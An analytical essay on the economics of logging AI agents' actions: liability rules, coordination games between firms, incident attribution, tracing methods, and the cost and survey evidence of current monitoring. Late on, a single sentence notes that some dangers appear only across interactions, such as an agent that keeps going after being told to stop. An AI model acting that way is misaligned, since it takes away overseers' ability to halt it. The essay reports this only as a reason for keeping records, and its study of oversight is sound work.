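Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, identified a related problem in rules that hold companies strictly liable for their employees' wrongdoing. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, illustrate the problem using the example of a securities firm that tapes its brokers' phone calls. The tapes discourage fraud, because brokers know the firm may catch them. But some brokers will commit fraud anyway, and the tapes make it more likely that the government will discover the fraud and fine the firm. Prosecutors can subpoena the tapes, and an American company can't withhold them by claiming a right against self-incrimination. In one case, the government used a firm's trading records and recorded calls against it.

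In Arlen and Kraakman's numerical example, five employees break the law if the firm does not monitor them, and the government detects each offence with probability 1/5. If the fine is *F* per offence, the firm expects to pay *5 × 1/5 × F*, which is *F*. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to 1/2, so the firm expects to pay 1.5*F* plus the cost of monitoring. Whatever the size of the fine, the firm is better off not monitoring, and a larger fine widens the gap.

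Even when monitoring reduces the firm's expected fines, the firm may save less than society gains. In a second version, monitoring cuts the number of offences from five to two and raises the chance of detection to 1/3, so expected fines fall from *F* to two-thirds of *F*. Society avoids three offences, each causing harm *h*. If the fine is 3*h*, the usual correction for a one-in-three chance of detection, monitoring saves the firm only *h*, a third of its worth to society. A larger fine could make up the difference, but the firm would then spend too much on other precautions and produce too little.

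To encourage monitoring, Arlen and Kraakman propose making liability depend on whether the firm monitored properly. A firm that did would escape liability, so it would have no reason to fear its own records. This works well only if courts know what proper monitoring looks like. Arlen and Kraakman accept that courts often won't know, but argue that even a poorly specified duty will produce some monitoring, while strict liability may produce none.

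The argument needs some adjustment for AI agents. Brokers behave better on tape because they fear punishment, and there is little reason to expect an agent to respond to a log the same way. A firm that keeps logs but never reads them therefore takes on the extra exposure without the deterrent effect. But records also reduce a deployer's own losses, whereas the only benefit of monitoring in Arlen and Kraakman's example is lower fines. In the base example, keeping records raises expected damages per incident from 2 million to 2.8 million, which is the perverse effect that Arlen described, but the firm saves more than that increase because its own losses fall by 3 million.

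Larger damages could reverse that result. Suppose courts applied Shavell's *h/q* correction by multiplying every firm's damages by five, because firms without records pay only one time in five. An incident would then cost the firm in the base example 15 million without records and 16 million with them, so it would not keep records even if they were free. To avoid this, courts would have to use a lower multiplier for firms with records. At 1/0.7, or about 1.4, a firm with records would expect to pay exactly the harm it caused, and recording would again be worth the full 180,000 to it.

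### Learning about one's own risk

A firm can also learn from its records, such as logs of near misses, how dangerous its agent is before anything serious happens. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) analyses whether liability rules give firms the right incentive to seek this information. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes and extends Shavell's results. Under strict liability, a firm acquires as much information as is best for society, because it bears the full cost of both accidents and precautions. Under negligence, the result depends on the details of the rule.

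In a hypothetical case, a deployer's agent has a 2% chance of causing an accident this year. The harm would be either 15 million or 1 million, with equal probability, depending on what data the agent can reach. An approval step costs 100,000 and halves the chance of an accident. The step prevents 150,000 of expected harm if an accident would cause 15 million, which justifies the cost, but only 10,000 if it would cause 1 million. A firm that doesn't know which applies would skip the step, because it prevents only 80,000 on average. A firm that knew the harm would be 15 million would take the step, for a net gain of 50,000. There is a 50% chance of that case, so knowing the size of the harm is worth 25,000 to society.

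The value to the firm depends on how the law treats it.

| Liability rule | Value to the firm of knowing |
| --- | --- |
| Strict liability, and victims can always trace the harm | 25,000 |
| Strict liability, but victims can trace the harm only one time in five | 0 |
| Negligence, and the court judges care by the true danger | 50,000 |
| Negligence, and the court judges care by what the firm knew | −50,000 |

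The first row shows Shavell's result for strict liability. The result fails in the second row because a firm that pays for only a fifth of the harm would never buy the approval step, whatever it learned. In the third row, a firm that doesn't know the danger has to buy the step every time to be safe from a negligence claim. Knowing the danger lets it buy the step only when necessary, which saves it 50,000 on average, twice what the knowledge is worth to society. This matches Kaplow and Shavell's argument, which Bajtelsmit and Thistle also report, that a negligence rule can give firms too much reason to seek information.

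In the last row, the court asks only whether the firm acted reasonably given what it knew. An uninformed firm can then skip the approval step without being negligent, but a firm that learns the danger is high has to pay for the step. The firm therefore does better by not investigating the danger, and logs strengthen this incentive because they can prove that it knew. Lawyers seem to limit forensic reports after security breaches out of a similar fear. A court can remove the advantage of not knowing by asking what the firm should have found out.

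Bajtelsmit and Thistle add insurance to the model and assume that firms dislike risk. A firm that investigates may learn that it is in the dangerous group and will face higher costs. A firm that stays ignorant can insure against being in that group as well as against the accident. They show that even free information can therefore leave a firm worse off, under both strict liability and negligence. This probably applies more to small firms than to large ones, which can absorb losses more easily.

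### A vendor that stops at the required minimum

A deployer's records also depend on what the AI system's vendor lets the deployer see. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, July 2026) models this as a game between a vendor and a deployer. A regulator imposes penalties at fixed rates and makes no choices of its own.

The vendor moves first. It chooses auditability *t*, between 0 and 1, and mitigation *e*, which is what it does to make the system safer. The deployer sees both choices, decides whether to adopt the system, and if so chooses how much to monitor it, *m*. Harm then occurs with probability *q = θ − e*, where *θ* is the risk without mitigation. Evidence that the regulator can act on emerges with probability

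*p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)*

so auditability and monitoring both make evidence more likely. The constants *α* and *β* measure by how much.

The vendor earns *B* if the deployer adopts. It pays for auditability and mitigation, whose costs rise at an increasing rate. It also expects a penalty of *λFq(p + Δ)*, where *λF* is the size of the penalty and *Δ* is extra exposure from independent audits, which the vendor can't control.

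The deployer gets the value of the system minus the cost of integrating and monitoring it. It also expects to lose *κq[1 − pδ/(1 + s)]*, where *κ* is its loss if harm occurs and *δ* is the share it could recover with good evidence if switching vendors cost nothing. A higher switching cost, *s*, reduces that share because a locked-in customer has less leverage.

Burnat and Davidson solve the game backwards, starting with the deployer. The deployer monitors until a little more monitoring would cost as much as it would recover, so a deployer with high switching costs monitors very little. The vendor anticipates this, and knows that the deployer will adopt the system if and only if its auditability reaches a fixed minimum, the procurement floor. Auditability above the floor would cost the vendor money and raise its expected penalty, even though the deployer would respond by monitoring slightly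 less. The vendor therefore stops at the floor. It also spends on mitigation only until the cost of a little more equals the penalty it would avoid. If penalties are unlikely, this is less than would be best for society. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, because the vendor meets the visible requirement but does too little to reduce the harm.

They work through three settings, with the risk before mitigation at 0.6 and the floor at 0.2.

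| Setting | Switching cost | Audit exposure | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Burnat and Davidson describe the numbers as illustrative and did not calibrate them to real firms. The zero in the last row results from audit exposure, not easier switching. They calculate that audit exposure of about 0.42 is enough to eliminate harm in this example at any switching cost, and exposure in the last row is 1. It is unknown how close a real audit would come to either figure, and they warn that an audit can become a formality.

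The result about the floor assumes that buyers pay nothing for auditability above it. In the first setting, a little more auditability costs the vendor about 0.49 per unit, of which 0.20 is direct cost and 0.29 is added exposure to penalties. The vendor would supply it if buyers would pay more than 0.49 per unit for it. In the third setting, there is no harm left that evidence could reveal, so more auditability would not expose the vendor to penalties, but the vendor still stops at the floor because nobody pays for more.

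There is some evidence from the food industry that buyers pay slightly more for better records. Pouliot found a premium of 2 to 3% for traceable cattle, but he couldn't separate the value of tracing from that of other qualities that came with it. Marketers who demand records from farms to pass on liability also raise the minimum standard for records themselves. Deployers might demand records from AI vendors in the same way if courts held deployers liable for faults in a vendor's system and they needed evidence to recover the money.

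In this model, evidence can only help the deployer recover losses, so the deployer also has no reason to fear its own monitoring. The firm in the base example is a deployer too, but its records can count against it. If the log that shows the vendor's fault also shows that the deployer ignored three warnings, the deployer will want to monitor even less than the table indicates.

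## Models in which several firms share the benefit of records

In the base example, the firm's records were worth 120,000 dollars a year to outsiders, and it didn't matter who those outsiders were. They include victims, business partners, competitors and the rest of the industry, and each group benefits differently. Some of them are firms that keep their own records, so the value of one firm's records can depend on what the others keep.

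### Who else gains

Records give victims someone to sue. He and colleagues argue that monitoring an agent, giving it a public reputation, or restricting what it can do will not compensate a person it has harmed, because none of these identifies a defendant. Even when a record names someone, that person may be only a stand-in for whoever was responsible. Part of the benefit to victims is a transfer, because the firm pays the extra compensation that records help them win. Society gains from the reduction in harm and from any extra care that firms take because they expect victims to find them.

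One firm's records can clear its partners of blame. Suppose a retailer's agent hands deliveries to a courier's agent, and a parcel of medicine goes to the wrong house. If the courier's log shows that its agent received the correct address, the retailer is not at fault. Clearing the retailer mostly moves the loss from one firm to the other. Together, the two firms gain only what they save on investigating and arguing, plus the benefit of repairing the right agent.

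Competitors running the same model or tool can fix a fault before it harms them if they hear about it. But the firm that found the fault has reasons to keep quiet, since publishing would reveal its own failure. Insurers that pool incident data could share what was learned with other firms, but only if someone kept records of the incident.

The last benefit is to the firms' shared reputation. Customers who can't tell one company's agent from another's may stop trusting all of them after one bad incident. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, describe a similar pattern in banking, where perceived weakness at one institution can weaken sound ones. Records can protect an industry by showing that only one firm was at fault. But they can also show that the fault lies in a model everyone uses, and some competitors gain customers from a rival's incident. The value of this benefit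 is therefore harder to estimate and may not always be positive.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

How much firms spend depends on how their records combine. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, analyses systems whose reliability depends on the sum of several parties' efforts (total effort), the smallest effort (weakest link) or the largest (best shot).

All three cases can occur with agent records. If firms pool reports about a fault in a shared model, each report adds to the evidence, which is close to the total-effort case. Reconstructing a task that passed through several companies is a weakest-link case, because one missing log breaks the trail. If two companies each hold a copy of the same message, either copy is enough, so this is a best-shot case.

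Some invented numbers show how the cases differ. Suppose a reconstruction succeeds with probability *1 − e^(−x)*, where *x* is the effort that counts, and each unit of effort costs 1. Success is worth 10 to the retailer and 2 to the courier. A firm that values success at *v* adds effort until *ve^(−x) = 1*, which gives a success rate of *1 − 1/v*. Acting alone, the retailer would choose a 90% success rate and the courier 50%.

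| How efforts combine | What the firms choose | Best for the two together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total effort | 90%, and the retailer pays for everything | 92% |
| Weakest link | At most 50%, and both pay | 83% |
| Best shot | 90%, and the retailer pays for everything | 92% |

In the total-effort and best-shot cases, the courier contributes nothing, but the result is still close to the best possible. The weakest-link case falls much further short, because the firm with the least at stake sets the level and the retailer has no reason to exceed it. Any lower level, including zero, is also stable if both firms match it.

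Varian finds that adding more parties makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. A larger group is more likely to include both someone who cares a great deal and someone who hardly cares. If reconstruction is mainly a weakest-link problem, longer chains of agents will be harder to trace even if the average firm's records don't get worse.

### Two games between partners

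Suppose the retailer and the courier each decide whether to keep records, which would cost each firm 70,000 a year. In the first game, each firm's records are worth 50,000 to itself and 50,000 to its partner, whether or not the partner keeps any. In the second, records are worth 100,000 to each firm, but only if both keep them. The figures are again invented.

| Choice | Records useful separately | Records useful only as a pair |
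| --- | --- | --- |
| Both record | Each gains 30,000 | Each gains 30,000 |
| Only the retailer records | Retailer loses 20,000, courier gains 50,000 | Retailer loses 70,000, courier gains nothing |
| Neither records | No gain or loss | No gain or loss |

When each firm's records are useful without the other's, each firm does better by not recording, because it saves 70,000 and gives up only 50,000, whatever its partner does. So neither records, although each would gain 30,000 if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A common format for logs would not solve it unless it also cut the cost of recording by more than 20,000. A contract could solve it if each firm promised to record as long as the other did, and each could check that the other had. This is realistic for a retailer and its regular courier, but less so for agents that find each other's services in the middle of a task.

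When the records are useful only as a pair, there are two stable outcomes, in which either both firms record or neither does. The retailer gains 30,000 by recording if the courier also records, and loses 70,000 if the courier doesn't, so it will record if it thinks there is more than a 70% chance that the courier will. A shared standard may be enough in this case, because neither firm wants to cheat once it expects the other to comply. That expectation is harder to sustain in a long chain. If five firms must all record, each has to believe that every one of the other four is about 91% likely to do so, assuming they decide independently.

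The two games also require different subsidies. If records are useful separately, a government would have to pay each firm a little over 20,000 every year to get both to record. For paired records, it could promise a little over 70,000 to any firm that records while its partner does not. If both firms believed the promise, both would record and the government would pay nothing.

Firms may also fail to keep a record when either firm's copy would be enough, because each would rather the other paid for it. Suppose a copy is worth 100,000 to each of two firms and costs 70,000 to make. A firm on its own would make the copy. With two firms, one may end up doing it regularly, but if neither knows which will, the only stable outcome in which both behave the same way is for each to record 30% of the time. As a result, no copy exists 49% of the time. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, makes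 the general point that free riding can make a system with more backups less reliable. A contract that names the firm responsible for keeping the copy would solve this problem.

### When a partner's carelessness lowers the value of care

Kunreuther and Heal study a case between the two games. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but not the bags transferred from other airlines. In their example with two airlines, an airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane. It also has a 10% chance of receiving one from the other airline if that airline doesn't screen. The loss would be 1,000 and screening costs 185. They chose the probabilities for easy arithmetic.

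If the other airline screens, an airline expects to lose 200 without screening, so it pays 185 to screen. If the other airline doesn't screen, the airline's expected cost is 285 with screening and 280 without, so it doesn't screen. Screening is worth 180 in the second case instead of 200, because it prevents no loss when a bomb transferred from the other airline would have destroyed the plane anyway. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which both airlines screen and one in which neither does.

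The effect is stronger in computer networks, where one infected machine can infect all the others. By Kunreuther and Heal's formula, with the same probabilities, protection is worth 180 to a firm with one unprotected neighbour and about 77 to a firm with nine. The value falls towards zero as the number of unprotected neighbours grows.

Their model is about preventing harm, but the same dependence applies to reconstruction. Let *a* be the value of a firm's records when its partner keeps none, and *b* the extra value when the partner keeps them too. If keeping records costs between *a* and *a + b*, it is stable for both firms to keep them and also for neither to. For the airlines, *a* is 180 and *b* is 20, so the range is narrow. For records that work only as a pair, *a* is zero and *b* is 100,000. For separately useful records, *b* is zero. Most agent logs probably have both kinds of value,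 since a firm can learn something from its own log but may need its partner's to settle a dispute.

Where both outcomes are stable, a few firms may be able to get the rest to switch. Heal and Kunreuther, in a more general model, describe the smallest group whose switch would lead everyone else to follow, and show that paying this group is the cheapest way to get everyone to switch. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require screening and let its members refuse bags from airlines that don't comply. A large payment company or cloud platform could similarly refuse tasks from agents whose owners keep no usable records, but only if other firms can't easily do without that company.

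### Chains in which no party holds the whole record

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose a design for investigating incidents that cross several companies, none of which holds the whole record. The design limits what an investigator may conclude according to the evidence available:

- An account pieced together from ordinary logs counts only as a hypothesis.
- A sealed log, with proof that nobody altered it or left out entries on the channels it covers, supports a description of what happened.
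- Replaying the events with one agent's actions removed can support a claim about cause.
- Naming a responsible company also requires independent records from separate organizations.

A firm can prepare for all but the last of these by itself, so its records have some value whatever its partners do. But a firm trying to clear its name will often want to show that another company was responsible, which it can't do alone.

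Joint records matter most when several agents could each have caused the harm. Suppose agents at two firms both forward the same confidential file to an outsider. If investigators replay the incident without either one of them, the file still leaks, so each firm can truthfully say that its own agent made no difference. Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate use of this tactic attribution laundering, and propose a measure to expose it:

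*ρ = [v(all) − sum of v(each)] / v(all)*

Here *v* is how far the chance of harm falls when investigators remove an agent, or all the agents, from the replay. In the example, removing both agents prevents the leak and removing only one does not, so *ρ* = (1 − 0)/1 = 1. If the file had passed through one agent and then the other, removing either would have prevented the leak, and *ρ* would be (1 − 2)/1 = −1. A value near 1 means the combination caused the harm and no single agent was decisive. But investigators need to replay the whole system to calculate *ρ*, so one firm that kept too few records could block the calculation for everyone.

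The design gives firms a fairly cheap way to check each other's logs. Each firm continuously publishes short codes computed from its log and discloses the contents only under legal process. The codes are cheap to keep for years and would expose later changes to the log. But they can't replace the contents, so somebody still has to pay to store the contents.

Sardianos and colleagues have specified this design but not built it, and they leave open whether companies could afford it at normal operating volumes. It also needs a standard format for exchanging records between organizations. Such a standard could solve the paired game, but none exists yet. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting agents to tools, has no audit function.

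### Linking an agent to an account

In other cases, one firm holds the record and someone else gets most of the benefit. For example, in the tracing method that Chocron and colleagues propose, an authorized body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, plants a signal for the agent to read. Model providers then search their logs for the signal, and each participating provider produces a ranked list of matching sessions.

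When the operator was not trying to hide, the search found every planted code that reached the model. Ordinary processing, such as summarizing a web page, can remove a code before it reaches the model. Signals carried by tone or topic survive such processing better but are less exact. In one test on synthetic conversations, the method found 96.4% of the marked ones and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations in the time window would produce about 150 false matches, so the provider would need people to review the list.

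The provider would pay for the search and the review, while the victim would get most of the benefit. The provider might learn that a customer's agent is misbehaving, but it might also lose the customer. The victim usually doesn't know which provider hosts the agent, so if one provider stays out of the scheme, none of its customers' agents can be traced this way. If operators who don't want to be found move to that provider, the scheme becomes a weakest-link problem among providers.

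### Whether debugging and billing already pay for enough

Chocron and colleagues' method relies mostly on account-linked logs that providers already keep. This raises a wider objection to the argument that firms underinvest, since firms need records for debugging and billing and may keep enough for those reasons alone. Outsiders would then benefit without a subsidy or a law.

*Irrelevant Internalities, Irrelevant Externalities, and Irrelevant Anxieties* (Haddock 2003) makes the general argument that people can benefit greatly from something others provide without benefiting from a little more of it. For example, a passer-by may love a neighbour's garden yet not notice if the neighbour worked a little harder on it. Econlib gives another example. Doubling the food supply in a famine greatly reduces robbery and rioting, but doubling it in a time of plenty probably has no noticeable effect on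 crime.

*Externality* (Buchanan and Stubblebine, 1962) provides the relevant test. One more unit of recording, beyond the level firms already choose, must benefit outsiders by at least as much as the firm would lose by providing it. As the economics newsletter Knowledge Problem explains, an external effect that fails this test is real but gives no reason to intervene, because correcting it would only move money around.

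In the base example without liability, whether it is worth paying the firm to keep records depends on the annual chance of an incident. At 8%, the firm keeps full records for its own benefit and outsiders gain 480,000, so paying it would change nothing. At 2%, the firm keeps no records and would need 90,000 to start, which is worth paying because outsiders would gain 120,000. At 1%, the firm would need 120,000 and outsiders would gain only 60,000, so paying it is not worthwhile.

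Debugging can change the result at 2%. Suppose debugging and billing already justify 100,000 of the 150,000 cost, and the remaining 50,000 would pay for recording approvals and handoffs and for protection against tampering. These additions would complete the record, so the whole benefit after an incident depends on them. Without liability, they are worth 60,000 a year to the firm, so it buys them and the objection is right. With liability as in the earlier example, they are worth only 44,000, which is 6,000 less than they cost, so the firm does not buy them. Outsiders then lose 136,000 a year, including some compensation they would have received.

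Real firms make this choice separately for each field in a record and each month of storage. Engineers want error messages and tool outputs, and the billing department wants the account and the amount of use. Keeping more of either kind of data would probably do little for outsiders. Neither group has much use for approvals or for logs that an outsider can verify. Debugging data also becomes less useful as engineers change the software, while a victim may complain months later. So the objection is strongest for the raw history of what an agent did, and weakest for records of authority, links between companies, and long storage.

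More recording can also harm outsiders. He and colleagues describe systems that identify an agent once per session, once per call or in every message. More frequent identification makes actions easier to trace, but it also lets a service connect more of an agent's activity over time, which somewhat reduces the privacy of the person the agent works for.

Haddock adds that a few people who care intensely may provide enough for everyone, as a few forest lovers in Oregon might preserve all the forest that most other people want. This works in the total-effort and best-shot models, where the retailer's spending also benefits the courier. It fails in the weakest-link model, because even an excellent log at the retailer can't replace a missing one at the courier. The retailer could pay the courier to keep a log, but Haddock's argument requires that the people on each side can find each other and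 bargain, and a person harmed by an unidentified agent doesn't know whom to pay.

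## Measurements and surveys of agent logging today

In the base example, full records cost the firm $150,000 a year. Published measurements cover only parts of such a cost, mainly the delay that recording adds to each action. Figures for storage, staff and privacy are harder to find. Most surveys of current practice come from companies that sell monitoring or security products.

### The delay that recording adds

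Nian and colleagues report that checking an agent's tool call and creating a tamper-evident record of it adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. They measured this on Aegis, a tool some of them built that sits between an agent and its tools. For each call, Aegis extracts the text, scans it for signs of danger and applies the firm's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve, and generates a signed record linked to the previous one. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, only 1% were delayed by more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a user would not notice the added delay.

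The timed steps were the extraction, the round trip to the server, the scan and the rule check. Nian and colleagues don't list saving the record among them. The figure also leaves out the wait for human approval, long-term storage, and the staff who write the rules and read the results. Even with Aegis, a firm would record only part of the chain of people and agents behind an action.

Results like this depend heavily on which parts of the system are tested. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) reports an average of 5 to 15 microseconds per decision under a 32-clause policy. This is roughly a thousandth of the Aegis figure because the test covered only the rule engine.

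*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) measures how long saving a record takes in Shaw's system, Oathpost, which saves a record of each decision before it answers the agent and gives no answer if it can't. At light load, a decision took 28.6 milliseconds of server time on average, and saving the record took 12.9 of them, or 45%. Each customer's records form a single chain, so the system has to add them one at a time. One customer's agents could make about 58 decisions a second before delays became long, although this ranged from 19 to 64 across five runs. Spread evenly, 58 a second is about five million a day, probably far more than most firms need. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, and a slow connection to the database reduced the rate to about one decision a second.

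A faster database setting, which confirms a record before it is safely on disk, saved about 2.4 milliseconds per decision. But in five simulated crashes, it lost the records of seven decisions that the agent had already received. The log still passed its tamper check each time, because the lost entries were the newest and the remaining chain was intact. With the safer setting, Shaw found no missing decisions in 70 runs.

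With the safer setting, the system refused nearly every request while the database was down, so a firm that insists on complete records has to stop its agent whenever the log fails. If the agent takes orders, stopping it could easily cost more than the milliseconds of delay. By default, Oathpost lets the agent continue and leaves a marker showing that the call ran without a decision.

### Storage, review and privacy

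Storing the decisions themselves seems cheap. When Shaw left the system with only 512 kilobytes of free space, it saved about 190 decisions before running out, which implies just under 3 kilobytes each. At a million decisions a day, a firm would need about one terabyte a year, a small expense for a business of that size. But these entries contain the tool call and the result of each rule, and leave out the agent's full conversation with the model. Agents usually resend much of that conversation at every step, so complete transcripts take up far more space.

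Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive for a hypothetical bank that uses agents to sign up new clients, but they give no figures. According to OpenAI's documentation, its compliance platform keeps logs for 30 days, and customers who want them for longer must build a system that downloads them continuously, so they pay for engineering work as well as storage. For its newer models, OpenAI also charges 10% more to customers who need their data to stay in a particular region.

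Reviewing alerts may cost more than storing logs. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless calls, or 6 out of 500. At that rate, a firm whose agents make 10,000 calls a day would get about 120 false alarms a day. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each and costs $50 an hour, the firm would spend about $73,000 a year on them, almost half the cost of full records in the base example. Six errors are too few to estimate the rate well, and a firm could tune its rules to reduce false alarms. It could also keep records without checking calls in real time and pay for review only after a complaint.

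Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its real-time safety checks from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more intensive one only on what the light check flags. People still have to judge the hard cases. A reviewer at the bank would need to know enough about lending to tell a defensible decision from a discriminatory one.

Srikumar and Nguyen also claim that firms currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk, but theirs is an opinion article without data on budgets. If they are right, many firms do not behave like the firm in the base example, which weighs the cost of records against the chance of an incident. That firm would keep better records for an agent that makes payments than for one that summarizes meetings. A firm that looks only at cost would treat the two agents alike, and it wouldn't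 change what it records if it had better information about risk.

They recommend that firms monitor their riskiest agents most closely, and cite network security, where engineers log perhaps one packet in a thousand. Sampling helps a firm notice patterns, but it is nearly useless for tracing. If a firm logged one email in a thousand, it would almost certainly have no record of a particular email that was misdirected.

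Detailed records also put privacy at risk. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, describe a workshop in Valencia where 30 experts discussed what they call the paradox of traceability: the logs that make an agent accountable can become a form of surveillance. For example, a hospital needs to be able to audit a medical agent, but the audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. Jenkins and colleagues suggest limiting who can see incident records and keeping routine conversations for less time than evidence that regulators need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established which privacy methods would leave enough detail for an audit.

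A leak of an agent's logs would harm outsiders as well as the firm, because the logs contain customers' data. A firm that ignores outsiders may therefore keep too many full conversations, which contain a lot of private information, and too few records of who approved an action, which contain almost none.

### Findings from public code and product documents

Nian and colleagues offer a scan of six open-source agent projects as evidence that traceability is poor. Their program, Agent Audit, reads source code without running it. It produced 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. Almost two-thirds concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

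Nian and colleagues call these security measurements rather than direct measurements of auditability. They argue that a project that fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. That is plausible for tampering, since an intruder who can run commands may also be able to edit the log. But the security of a project's tools doesn't determine how thoroughly it logs, or whether it logs at all. The six projects also include research software, such as a simulated town and a benchmark, whose makers had little reason to equip it for legal disputes.

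The number of findings may also be too high. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version of the program on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, it classified 615 of its 680 findings as likely false alarms. Most of those reflected a deliberate choice to trust plug-ins. The false-alarm rate may be much lower for the six projects, but their 617 findings are best treated as possible problems that still need checking.

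*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) gives more direct evidence, at least about what users can see. It draws on public information about 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. Ten of the agents provide detailed traces of their actions and visible reasoning, while another six show only a summary of their reasoning. Twelve offer no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. For many business products, the public information was not enough to tell whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

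Only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments when asked to correct the Index's entries. The Index therefore measures what developers disclose. A company may keep detailed logs and never mention them, and a trace on a user's screen may disappear when the session ends. The results on identification may be more useful for traceability because outsiders can check them. Only seven agents have stable, published details that let a website recognize them. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent is the only one that signs its requests, which lets the receiving website verify their origin.

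Twenty of the 30 agents can connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Duraphe argues in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that the July 2026 version of MCP gives better control over which agents can reach which systems but still lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging.

That criticism is mostly right, though the July version does make records easier to link. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, the standard now fixes the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier from one program to the next. If every program along the way uses them, an investigator can follow a tool call from the user's application to the tool's server and whatever that server contacts. Each request also carries the name and version of the program that sent it. But the maintainers are phasing out MCP's own logging feature and directing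 developers to outside tools such as OpenTelemetry, a common standard for software monitoring data.

None of these changes requires anyone to keep a record or note who approved an action. Shared names make it easier to combine two firms' logs, but only if both firms keep them.

### How long model providers keep data

A deployer that doesn't plan how to keep its own records depends on the model provider's defaults. OpenAI's documents and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *API and data retention* show that these defaults vary more between products than between companies.

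| Provider and data | Default retention | Available if a victim complains on day 40? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, logs for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days | Usually not |
| OpenAI, stored responses from its Responses interface | At least 30 days | Not guaranteed |
| OpenAI, stored state of agents and conversations | Until deleted | Yes, unless someone deleted it |
| Anthropic, inputs and outputs through its programming interface | Deleted within 30 days | Usually not |
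| Anthropic, compliance transcripts of Claude Code and Cowork sessions on users' machines | 6 years | Yes |

Both companies may keep data for longer if the law requires it, but they generally have nothing to search if a customer has a zero-retention agreement. When an agent uses an outside MCP server, the server's owner sets its own retention period.

Engineers probably choose among these products for reasons such as price and speed, so whether evidence survives until day 40 may depend on a choice made without retention in mind. Deleting customer data quickly protects privacy, and deployers can save their own copies as the agent runs, so a short default retention period doesn't show neglect by the provider.

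Providers have also begun to need records for their own safety work. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some dangers become visible only across several interactions, such as when an agent keeps going after someone tells it to stop. But many customers have promised not to let anyone else keep their data. OpenAI plans to run automated checks on content that the customer stores, or that OpenAI stores under the customer's encryption keys, and to give its staff only a limited alert. Since June 2026, Anthropic has instead required retention for its Mythos-class models, including for customers that previously had zero retention.

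### Surveys of firms that use agents

Splunk, a Cisco company that sells monitoring software, published a survey in October 2026, and *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports the main results. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) summarizes a February survey by Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud. Both articles paraphrase the survey questions, and the answers could depend on the exact wording.

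| Sponsor | Respondents | Question, as reported | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Splunk | 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering | Does your organization have clearly defined ownership and accountability for monitoring AI? | 38% said not yet |
| Splunk | Same | What is your main challenge in observing AI? | 42% said a different team is responsible |
| Splunk | Same | Is it important to see AI hallucinations (false outputs), and can you monitor for them effectively? | 85% said it is important, 58% said they can |
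| Arkose | 300 business leaders | Could you prove that an agent caused an incident? | 26% were very confident |
| Arkose | Same | Do you expect a material security or fraud incident driven by an AI agent within 12 months? | 97% said yes |
| Arkose | Same | What share of your security budget goes to AI-agent risk? | 6% on average |

Both sponsors benefit if readers conclude that they are behind and need to buy something. This may affect which questions the sponsors ask and which results they publicize, even if the answers are accurate.

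Splunk asked about monitoring, which means noticing problems as they happen. A firm could monitor its agents poorly and still have complete logs in storage. The respondents may not know what their legal or compliance colleagues keep, especially the 42% who say AI belongs to another team.

The 26% in the Arkose survey seems closer to a measure of traceability, but many of the other 74% may have been fairly confident. Arkose sells protection against other people's bots, so some respondents may have been thinking of an outsider's agent attacking their website. Proving who sent that agent is a different problem from reconstructing what one's own agent did.

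The 97% is hard to take literally as a forecast of the kind of incident in the base example. If the chance of such an incident were 97% a year, records would be worth $2.9 million a year to the firm, ignoring liability, and it would readily spend $150,000 on them. The respondents probably had smaller incidents or outside attacks in mind. The 6% share is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the budgets and what else they have to cover.

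Stojan also cites a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which reports that 68% of organizations cannot reliably tell an agent's activity from a person's in their logs. About 43% let agents use shared accounts, and 31% let them act under an employee's identity. The Alliance describes the note as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed, and it draws on vendors' surveys that used different methods. These are still the most relevant survey results because they concern what the logs contain. A firm that cannot tell agents from people in its logs may be unable to show that its agent took an action, even though the action was logged.

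### Low investment and underinvestment

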